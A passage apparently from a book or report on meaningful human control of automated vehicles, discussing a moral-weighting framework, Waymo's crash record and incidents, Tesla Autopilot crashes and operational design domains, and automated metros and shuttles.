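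The balance factor, meant to keep designers from neglecting anyone, does very little. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number and cannot change which path wins. For the weights in the last column, the published formula gives a factor of about 0.40. (The paper prints 0.487 for an equally uneven split, which does not match its own formula.) The totals become 0.27 and 0.32, and staying behind still wins. The factor matters only if someone's weight is exactly zero, because every path then scores zero. A designer could therefore still effectively ignore the cyclist by giving her a weight of 0.01.

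### Weights, missed people and proxies

The Delft framework does not specify who should choose the weights. Suryana starts with equal weights for simplicity but says that real situations often call for unequal ones. A company that sells rides would have a commercial reason to favour the passenger if it made the choice. With this method, however, outsiders can examine the weights. A regulator could read them directly or infer possible weights from a car's decisions. In the example above, a car that stays behind must give the policymaker a weight of more than about 0.47, provided the other two weights are equal. No such figure is available for an end-to-end network. The method can therefore help identify a car that recognises a fact but gives it too little weight.

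The method does not help a person whom the car has failed to perceive. The simulation supplied the cyclist's exact position. On a street, a car that had not detected her would most likely treat the space around it as empty. Since the formulas give the cyclist a perfect score whenever the car is far enough away, every path would then get a perfect score for her. A wrong label could have the same effect, since a formula reserved for cyclists would not have applied to Elaine Herzberg while Uber's software labelled her a vehicle or "other". Suryana accepts the general point, and one of the propositions accompanying the dissertation is that tracking human reasons must extend from perception and prediction to evaluation and control.

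Even with perfect perception, a high score may not mean that the car has recognised a reason. The scores change if the cyclist moves or the car stays behind her for longer, as the tracking condition requires. But they would stay the same if she waved the car past, if she were a wobbling eight-year-old, or if the driver were a friend escorting her home, even though each of these changes the reasons for and against overtaking. This is because the formulas contain only distance, time and lane position. These are proxies for safety and comfort, as snow was a proxy for wolves, and they work in the cases their designers had in mind.

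Unlike the formulas, GPT-4.1 may well respond to the child or the wave if a prompt mentions them. But its decision also changes with things that should make no difference, such as the length of its answer. That makes it too inconsistent for an open road, and the formulas are also unsuitable there because they respond only to the factors written into them.

### Which limits have changed

Driving software is no longer always limited to the kinds of object and behaviour that its developers listed or trained it on, although that was a reasonable generalisation before 2025. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025), for example, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict from video whether pedestrians will cross, without task-specific training. The cyclist experiments also show that a list of reasons in ordinary language can change a model's decision without retraining.

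Results on gestures are more mixed. *RSC-GestureNet* improves on earlier recognisers for Chinese traffic-police signals, and its tests include low light and motion blur. But those signals form a fixed code, which is easier to recognise than a builder waving a car round a hole. Researchers have not yet shown that machines can reliably read informal gestures in moving traffic, or that a model's stated reasoning is linked to the path it chooses.

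Response time is the other remaining limit. When Suryana and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 to a simulated car, the car matched the cyclist's speed while it waited for a decision. The system asked the model each question twice, and a third time to settle any disagreement. The delay was acceptable because waiting behind a bicycle is safe. Even the short answers in the earlier tests took about 4 to 6 seconds, and a car at 40 miles per hour covers 70 to 100 metres in that time. Faster models and computers will shorten the delay, but a car cannot wait for such an answer when a child steps out from between parked cars.

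## Driverless taxis in a mapped service area: crash rates and unmapped events

Waymo runs its driverless taxis only inside mapped service areas, so they do not have to cope with every street. Their crash record there is the strongest evidence that restricted operation works on public roads. But power cuts, floods and shootings also happen inside those areas, and maps cannot show them in advance.

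### How a company sets up a service area

When a company starts work in a new city, people drive the cars. In April 2025, Waymo was about to begin collecting data in Tokyo on test rides with human drivers, according to a Reuters report cited in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). The map made from such drives stores features that rarely change, such as lane edges, kerbs, traffic lights and railway crossings. It also limits the routes a car may choose, so the company can close a road to its whole fleet by editing the map.

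The company then opens a small area and enlarges it. Waymo began service in San Antonio in February 2026 with 60 square miles of the city, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). That spring its taxis ran in ten metropolitan areas, and it was preparing for service in more than 20 cities, according to CBS News' *Waymo launches pothole data-sharing program in Austin*. Waymo can also limit service from day to day because of weather, keeping its cars off certain roads when heavy rain is likely or suspending service across a whole city.

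A service area can also shrink. Waymo's operational design domain in California still included freeways in August 2026, but in November the state's DMV barred the cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" after several had driven into construction zones closed to traffic. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* adds that one car tried to get around a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It had recalled its cars over freeway construction zones earlier in the year and returned to freeways in the summer, so its first remedy had not been enough.

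### The crash record

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires from every company running automated cars. For the human benchmark, it starts with police crash records and total mileage in the same counties, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

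The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance. It includes crashes that were another driver's fault. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from the counts, with the usual assumption that crashes occur independently. They don't account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

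| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Injury, vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% | −94% to −98% |
| Injury, one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% | −36% to −58% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | −85% to −97% |
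| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | −74% to −94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% | −64% to −92% |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed version of the comparison and covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at junctions than the human benchmarks. The figures have hardly changed since, although the mileage is now almost five times as large and the software has changed many times.

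Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement. A car can do less to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind, though it can avoid stopping in unexpected places.

### Disputes over the comparison

Critics can fairly object that the average human driver is too easy a standard. Waymo replies that the average is what its taxis replace, and that no crash rate exists for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's advantage in that rate would fall from 82% to 64%.

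The human benchmark also varies more between cities than Waymo's own injury rate does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The gap between Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 65% reduction in Los Angeles therefore reflects differences in the human rate more than differences in how the taxis drive. This makes the weighting by district important, and Waymo concedes that it cannot adjust for time of day. Still, its overall advantage would disappear only if the human injury rate were overestimated by a factor of more than five, and no critic's objection would explain an error nearly that large.

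Underreporting could bias the comparison in either direction. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, where it finds reductions of 95% and 82%. Waymo also reports its own crashes, though it is legally required to do so and NHTSA can investigate gaps. It classes an injury as serious only with the help of a police report, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get one in time. With only three serious crashes, a few unknown cases would change that row of the table considerably.

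Waymo's staff wrote the main studies. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo answers that the papers passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. Compared with recent car models with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Insurance claims do not depend on police records, but the insurer, Swiss Re, worked with Waymo on the study.

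*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in each group's total, which requires no mileage data. It covers every company that reports to NHTSA, and its results agree in direction with Waymo's, for example on junctions. This makes it a useful check on the pattern of crashes, but it cannot confirm the rates, and the crash reports still come from the companies.

The figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes, and San Antonio, where one drove into a flood. A new city may have hazards that the earlier cities did not.

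### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a very long driving record may not show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Suppose human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile. If Waymo's cars were equally dangerous, the chance of seeing no deaths in *m* miles would be *e* to the power −*rm*. That chance falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3, so the cars would have to drive about 3/*r* miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are safer.

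At 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is about 240 million miles. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which puts the required distance between 214 and 273 million miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are enough at all but the lowest of those rates.

The calculation assumes that no one has died, however, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths. One death would raise the required distance at the 1.26 rate to about 376 million miles, and three would raise it to about 615 million. Three is the highest number consistent with the first row of the table, unless a crash of unknown severity was also fatal. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths. At its pace in the first half of 2026, roughly 100 million miles in six months,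 it would reach 376 million around the end of the year.

The national rate is also a rough standard for city taxis because it includes deaths on freeways and country roads. It counts a death once even when two cars were involved, whereas any fatal crash involving a Waymo car would count against Waymo. A proper test would use local rates for vehicles involved in fatal crashes, which Waymo has published and intends to use.

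### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). The cars' map included the junctions and their traffic lights, but it could not show that the lights were off.

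According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars are designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car requested confirmation from remote assistance that it was safe to go. This precaution dated from the early days of the service and had worked in smaller power cuts. During this outage, so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

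Suppose 20 remote assistants can each answer one request a minute, and 30 requests arrive every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes, even if the assistants answer every request correctly. Remote assistance works well when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once.

Disrupted mobile networks may have been a second cause of the jams. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut affected these networks, and treats the jams as a warning about cars that lose contact with remote staff. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. A driver stuck behind a stationary taxi could not tell which cause was responsible. Stanford CIS adds that some taxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for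 a system that handles each car separately.

Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that the cars would cross dark junctions with less delay and send fewer requests for help. It also promised to improve emergency planning with the city.

This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions. A car that crosses dark junctions more readily has to be better at noticing an officer telling it to wait.

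### Officers and emergency scenes

On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal to stop at a junction. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* relays this account from Waymo's filing with NHTSA. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car followed the officer's directions before losing sight of them.

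So the car had recognised the gesture and acted on it, which is harder than anything the small language models managed in the gesture tests. But it apparently lacked the understanding that an order to stop stays in force until the officer changes it. A human driver would know this without keeping the officer constantly in view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November and filed a recall on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covered 4,488 cars, the entire driverless fleet.

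In Austin, a Waymo car blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting. Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train* describes it standing across the road until a police officer moved it. Waymo told CBS News that the car had been trying to make a U-turn to clear the way. If so, the software detected the need to make room but began a manoeuvre that temporarily blocked more of the road than staying put would have. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to handle its cars. That training probably helps, but moving a taxi still takes an officer away from other work.

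### Floods in San Antonio and San Francisco

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed but drove in, and the flood carried it into Salado Creek. Another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

The car had detected the water, so detection was not the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted by Waymo, says that on faster roads the cars might slow but not stop for a possibly impassable lane, but it does not explain why. The software may have underestimated the danger the water posed, or it may have only slowed the car when uncertainty about the flood should have made it stop. People also misjudge floods, because the surface hides the depth, but a driver who sees that the water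 might be too deep has enough reason to turn round without knowing the exact depth.

Waymo first restricted where its cars could go, without changing how the software made driving decisions. On the day of the accident, it used weather rules and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It also suspended passenger service in San Antonio for several weeks. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

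A storm on 18 November tested the same approach in San Francisco. Waymo had followed the forecast and cut its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One taxi still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several taxis causing traffic jams. Reducing the fleet must have kept some cars out of trouble, but a regional forecast doesn't show which junctions will flood, because that depends on their drains. The April recall had also dealt only with faster roads, so it may not have applied to these streets.

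### Railway crossings

On 7 March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped between a railway crossing's lowered arm and the tracks as a train approached. According to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*, Waymo said that the warning lights had only just begun to flash and that the software calculated that braking hard enough to stop before the arm could cause a rear-end collision. The car was empty, and the train passed without hitting it.

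Waymo says the car stood more than 2.5 metres (8.2 feet) from the tracks and was in no danger. A lawyer quoted in CBS News' *Riders share views on Waymo safety after viral incident videos* doubted the distance after watching the video. The Texas motor vehicle department tells drivers to stop at least 15 feet from the nearest rail, nearly twice the distance Waymo gave. The software had weighed the risk of a crash from behind against the risk of a collision with a train. The crash from behind would probably have been much less serious, but the choice also depended on how likely each was, and Waymo has not published those estimates.

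The company stopped routing cars over similar crossings while it reviewed the case, and pointed to more than 300 similar encounters without trouble. By the same kind of calculation as for deaths, one bad stop in about 300 is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.6%, which would be far too high for a railway crossing.

In mid-November another Waymo car stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego as the crossing arms came down. Two passengers got out, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, and the empty car then reversed through the lowered arm. That was probably the right decision, since breaking the arm was better than risking a collision with the trolley. The transit agency is investigating why the car stopped on the tracks.

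### Where a machine is and what happens there

A map boundary limits where a car drives but not what happens there, so restricting the service area worked better against some of these events than others. A railway crossing stays in one place, so Waymo could remove the danger by routing cars around it. Flooding depends partly on location and partly on weather that forecasters can predict, so map changes and weather rules help but miss an occasional junction. A shooting can happen on any street, and an officer can start directing traffic at any junction, so the car has to recognise these events when it meets them.

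Removing places from the service area can also lead to more injury crashes, if the crash figures are right. Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers and cover roughly half a million miles a day. If people drove those miles instead, a day without any Waymo service would lead to between one and two extra injury crashes across the country. A few hours' pause in one flooded city would add far fewer and is easy to justify, but an indefinite shutdown until the cars can interpret every scene would be much harder to justify.

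The low average crash rate is therefore a good answer to the complaint that the taxis should not be on the streets because they miss things that people notice. Missing these things matters mostly because somebody may be hurt, and on the available evidence far fewer people are. Anyone who makes this complaint has to explain why the pedestrians and cyclists the taxis did not injure should count for less.

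A low crash rate is a poor answer to the complaint that a car ignored a particular person it should have responded to. If a taxi delays help for someone bleeding at the scene of a shooting, that person gains nothing from the junctions it crossed safely that week. The delay would not appear in the crash figures, which include only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. As with the school buses, nothing suggests that Waymo must accept such failures to have fewer collisions. It corrected the hand-signal fault with a software update, with no sign that the cars became worse at avoiding pedestrians as a result.

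## Limits by road type: Tesla's Autopilot and cars that check their own limits

A driverless taxi will not drive outside its mapped service area. Tesla's Autopilot, sold to private drivers, was also meant only for certain roads, but that limit was mostly stated in the owner's manual. Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, with steering that holds the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Two men in Florida, one in 2016 and one in 2019, died while using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

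### Two trucks in Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, near Williston, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car went under the trailer, which tore off the car's roof and killed its driver. The weather was clear, and the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a similar crash in Delray Beach, where a Tesla Model 3 went under a trailer shortly before dawn on 1 March 2019. In both cases, the NTSB's finding of probable cause listed the truck driver's failure to give way first, followed by the car driver's inattention.

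| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Divided highway with junctions | Divided highway with 34 side roads and driveways in 5 miles |
| Speed (limit) | 74 mph (65) | 69 mph (55) |
| Autopilot in use | 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip | Last 9.9 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel | Detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes | Not detected in the last 7.7 seconds |
| Warnings to hold the wheel | Seven on the display, six of them followed by a chime | None |
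| What the car registered of the truck | Nothing | Camera tracked it inconsistently; radar and camera never agreed |
| Braking before impact | None | None |

The Williston car's software did not detect the truck. Tesla had designed its automatic emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and the system would brake for an object it could not classify only if both the camera and the radar detected it. Other manufacturers' cars had the same limitation. When NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track after the crash, neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. The agency found no defect and in January 2017 closed its inquiry, which covered 43,781 cars (NHTSA, *Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017).

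A car that cannot detect crossing traffic can still be useful on a freeway, where no traffic crosses. Restricting Autopilot to such roads was therefore a sensible way to deal with this weakness, as long as drivers followed the restriction.

### A limit in the manual

The manual for the Williston car said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for "highways and limited-access roads". A driver on US Highway 27A could reasonably have thought this included his road. The manual also explained that Tesla meant highways that traffic enters and leaves by ramps, and US-27A is not one of them.

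The NTSB distinguishes hard constraints, which the car imposes, from soft ones, which the driver has to observe. The seat belt was a hard constraint, because Autopilot would not switch on unless the driver had fastened it. Road type was a soft constraint, although the car had the information to enforce it. The software rated roads using satellite positioning and commercial map data. It rated the undivided road where the driver began his trip "non-preferred" and limited him to 5 mph over the speed limit. It rated US-27A "preferred", apparently because of its median, and would have let him drive at 90 mph. The car's behaviour therefore suggested that US-27A was suitable for Autopilot, although it was unsuitable according to the manual.

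After the crash, Tesla shortened the time a driver could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning appeared, and made that time depend partly on road type. Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings. In the Delray Beach car, travelling at 69 mph, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds, or some 770 metres. The driver died less than 10 seconds after switching on the automated steering, before that warning was due.

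In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards restricting systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. By January 2020 the NTSB had found the other five companies' responses acceptable, but Tesla had not officially replied. During another investigation, Tesla told the agency that operational design domain limits did not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Tesla also said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

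This argument has some merit. An attentive driver would have seen either truck in time, and few people think ordinary cruise control should switch itself off on a country road. But NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) explains that J3016 defines the operational design domain for any "driving automation system", a term that covers Levels 1 to 5. Tesla's manual also listed the conditions that the company said did not apply. The argument's larger weakness is that it assumes the driver will stay attentive, although people monitor automation poorly.

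The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that manufacturers had such safeguards. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so but would act if it found a safety defect. The NTSB listed NHTSA's failure to develop such a check among the factors that contributed to the Delray Beach crash.

NHTSA later investigated Autopilot for a defect, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. The software update made warnings more prominent and added checks on drivers' attention, including when they used Autosteer away from limited-access highways, but still let them use it there. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry into whether the recall was adequate.

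### What the driver has to notice

Without enforcement, the driver has to remember the limit and notice when the road falls outside it. The car gives little help, because it holds its lane and speed on an unsuitable road just as it does on a freeway. Each trip without trouble can also make the road seem more suitable than it is. The Williston driver had just spent nearly half an hour on a two-lane road that was even further from what the manual described. The Delray Beach driver took the same route to work every day, and his wife said he had been vigilant when she rode with him and Autopilot was on.

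George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested how people respond when a partly automated car fails without warning. In a driving simulator, 24 people each drove a 1.4-kilometre rural road nine times, once by hand and eight times with automated steering. The car kept to 50 km/h and overtook slower traffic. Once in every automated run, it steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected him, and the driver had to steer away to avoid a collision.

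The researchers compared two ways of dividing steering between the driver and the automation. Under shared control, both applied force to the wheel throughout. Under traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed against the wheel, then gave the driver full control. Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations later under traded control, and their minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist was 0.35 standard deviations lower. The researchers measured the driver's response differently in the two modes, which may account for part of the difference in reaction time.

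Slower reactions were also associated with a stronger feeling of being in control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Under shared control, drivers felt more in control and also reacted faster, which doesn't fit the possible explanation that feeling in control makes people complacent. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late correction has to be larger, so drivers feel they are doing more. In either case, how much in control drivers feel is a poor guide to how quickly they will step in.

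The researchers treat these results as preliminary. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from a university community. They had been told that the system might cause collisions, and it failed in every automated run, so they had good reason to stay alert. A commuter who has used the same system without trouble for a year would probably react more slowly.

The experiment also gave drivers a cue that the men in Florida didn't have. When the simulated car went wrong, the steering wheel moved and the car headed for someone. The Teslas kept going straight when they should have braked. It is probably even harder to notice that a car has left its operational design domain, because the car may not have made any error at that point.

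### Cars that check their own limits

In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, told NHTSA that driving systems should enforce their own operational design domains instead of relying on users to do so. Enforcing a limit on road type requires little more than a map. A lock that allowed Autopilot only on roads with entry and exit ramps would have kept it off in both Florida crashes. The two men would then have had to steer for themselves, though nobody can know whether they would have seen the trucks.

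The same lock would not have helped in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane on a multi-lane highway and into the paved wedge beside an exit ramp, where the car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died, and the NTSB concluded that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. The highway was much closer to the kind of road Autopilot was meant for. Tesla's published conditions included clear lane markings, but images recorded there after the crash show a faded one. A map used to classify roads cannot reliably show the current condition of their lane markings.

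The car has to detect conditions like this visually. Ünal and colleagues tested four vision-language models on 232 features, measuring how often the models found the feature each image was chosen to show. They ran a second test on Mapillary Vistas, an existing collection of street photographs with fewer and more common categories. They also measured how many of the models' reports were correct in that second test.

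| Model | Features found, 232-feature test | Features found, street photographs | Reports that were correct, street photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 98% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 91% | 80% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 94% | 46% |

The researchers consider 73% too low for a car to rely on the model alone, but good enough to help people check routes in advance. The images in the first test were also easier than many real scenes, since most were taken in daylight and all showed the feature clearly. Newer models will probably do better. A moving car also captures several images of the same stretch of road, but these probably help less than they would if misses were independent, because a model that misreads a worn marking in one image will often misread it in the next. With independent misses, a 27% miss rate per image would fall to 2% over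 three images.

Gemini also raised false alarms. On the street photographs, 29 of every 100 features it reported were wrong. If the car stopped or handed over to the driver at each report, the check would itself create a hazard in dense traffic, and drivers might learn to ignore it.

GPT-4o found 40% of the features when the researchers gave it a plain list of them. It found 73% when they divided the list among five specialised prompts, each with instructions for reasoning step by step. When they asked it to identify the type of street first, and then to consider only features that suited that type, it found 22%. The researchers think mistakes in the first step carried over into the second. A car that used its camera to judge the road type and then decided what else to look for could fail in the same way.

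### Domains defined by moral situation

Some researchers want the boundary to depend on what is at stake for people as well as on roads and weather. George and colleagues draw on earlier work by Cavalcante Siebert and others, which holds that a system under meaningful human control needs a clearly defined "moral operational design domain" and a mechanism for keeping the system within it. The drivers' study did not test this requirement.

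*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed proposal but does not test it in a vehicle. It defines a domain by the goals that a car may trade against one another without asking the driver, and by the conditions for entering, staying in and leaving that domain. In its example, a car on a highway may balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow. The driver has accepted a trip up to 20% longer. If the car is 85% confident that the delay will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

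A car can calculate those exit conditions from its route and speed, but conflicts between people's interests are harder to detect. Rakow and colleagues describe a car whose goals are to save time and to avoid making cyclists uncomfortable, but which cannot detect discomfort. When it passes a cyclist too closely, it detects no conflict, so a rule requiring it to hand over control when there is a conflict never takes effect.

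This makes the remedy partly circular. A limit is meant to keep the car out of situations it cannot interpret, but a car that has to recognise those situations for itself needs much the same ability as it would need to interpret them. A rule against moving while someone might be trapped underneath would not have stopped the Cruise car in San Francisco if the rule had depended on the software that wrongly located the woman beside the car.

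A car can sometimes detect its own uncertainty without being able to resolve it. Waymo's car on East Oltorf Street did this when it stopped and sent a query about whether the school bus's signals were active. But the software can be uncertain only about something it has registered, and the Tesla at Williston had no record of the truck.

Designers can also base the limit on something easier to detect. One solution Rakow and colleagues offer for the cyclist is to disable close overtaking. The car would then have to detect a cyclist but not judge how she felt, and it would sometimes wait behind cyclists who wouldn't have minded being passed closely. Road type is similarly a rough substitute for the absence of crossing traffic. Enforcing a road-type limit would have kept Autopilot off many miles of road where no truck was about to cross, but the car could have enforced it without detecting a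 truck.

A limit by road type also takes effect earlier than a car's check of its own limits. At Delray Beach, the truck began to cross about four seconds before the impact. Even if the car had immediately detected a situation it could not handle, it would have had less than four seconds to alert a man whose hands were apparently off the wheel. A map-based lock would have stopped the driver from switching on the automated steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, when the truck had not yet begun to cross.

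## Separate lanes and closed sites

A lock that kept Autopilot on freeways would depend on somebody having already built roads without crossing traffic. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed going further and building roads to suit the machine. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, they suggested, may still be under meaningful human control if the design of the road prevents it from meeting them. They devote only a few sentences to the idea, but it amounts to an argument:

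1. A vehicle has to respond only to the moral reasons that can arise where it operates.
2. The only moral reasons it cannot respond to are those that concern pedestrians and cyclists.
3. Its road keeps pedestrians and cyclists out of its way.
4. Therefore the vehicle responds to every moral reason that can arise there, as the tracking condition requires.

The first premise is plausible. In the same paper's example, a driverless car does not need to be able to follow the laws of armed conflict. The second is weaker, because software that misreads a cyclist may also misread a fallen load or a driver making way for an ambulance.

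The third premise is an empirical claim about roads. It can have exceptions, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond only on a sufficient number of occasions. How many intrusions are acceptable depends on what the vehicle does when somebody gets in. As an invented example, suppose people stray onto a separated track 50 times a year and the vehicle fails to stop for 1 in 100 of them. It would fail about once every two years. On a street where 500 people a day crossed its path, the same vehicle would fail about five times a day.

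The paper's example, separate lanes for automated and conventional vehicles, does not satisfy the premise by itself, because a cyclist can ride into either lane.

### Metros

Fully automated metros come closest to keeping everyone out. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) reports that 42 cities had 64 of them in 2018, with 1,026 kilometres of line. The trains run on tracks that other traffic cannot reach, and staff in a control room watch the line. Some stations have doors along the platform edge to keep waiting passengers from falling onto the track. Copenhagen's metro has run without drivers since 2002 and around the clock since 2009.

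Calvert and colleagues know of no major accident, injury or death on an automated railway caused primarily by a failure of the automation. Automated lines date back to the 1980s, so this is a strong record. But it excludes accidents in which the automation played a lesser part, and those involving people who got onto the track by themselves. There is also little systematic data on minor mishaps, and the chapter gives no distance travelled from which to calculate a rate.

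People and trains regularly meet at the platform, where the doors make the machine's task much easier, as they do in a lift. A sensor has to detect whether something is blocking the doorway, but not whether the person in it is boarding, leaving or holding the door for a friend. If it detects anything, the train waits, which is normally safe. A harder case is a passenger caught between the train doors and the platform doors after both have closed. Designers can fit a sensor in the gap or make the gap too narrow to stand in, and neither solution involves interpreting what the passenger is doing.

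### The Rivium shuttle

The ParkShuttle, a line of driverless minibuses near Rotterdam, uses a cheaper and less complete form of separation. It links a metro station to the Rivium business park. Trials began in 1997, and the first shuttles ran from 1999 to 2001. Six new shuttles took over in 2005, on a 1.8-kilometre track with magnets in the asphalt to help them navigate. They travel at up to 32 km/h, according to *Driverless electric vehicles at Businesspark Rivium near Rotterdam (the Netherlands)* (Boersma, Mica and colleagues, 2018).

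The Advanced Transit Association lists eight level crossings on the ParkShuttle route, five for pedestrians and three for cars, with barriers to control the crossing traffic. On the first track, the only other separation was a one-metre fence and a strip of bushes, according to *Pilot project*, an early description of the system. Most automated public transport had complete separation for safety, but the ParkShuttle's builders put the track at ground level to save money and relied partly on the vehicle's sensors.

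Some people still walked or cycled along the track, skaters used it for its smooth asphalt, and cyclists took its overpass as a shortcut. This was unsurprising, since planners had originally designed the track as a cycle lane. When a shuttle detects someone, it brakes to a stop and sounds its horn, and an operator in the control room can speak to the person over an intercom or go to the track. Boersma and colleagues write that this doesn't happen very often, but they give no count.

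The first shuttles also stopped for pigeons and windblown newspapers. The manufacturer, 2getthere, added a second laser scanner and adjusted the settings so that the shuttles would ignore both but still stop for people. The company assumed that birds would fly away. So even on a mostly separate track, the software had to determine which of the objects it detected mattered.

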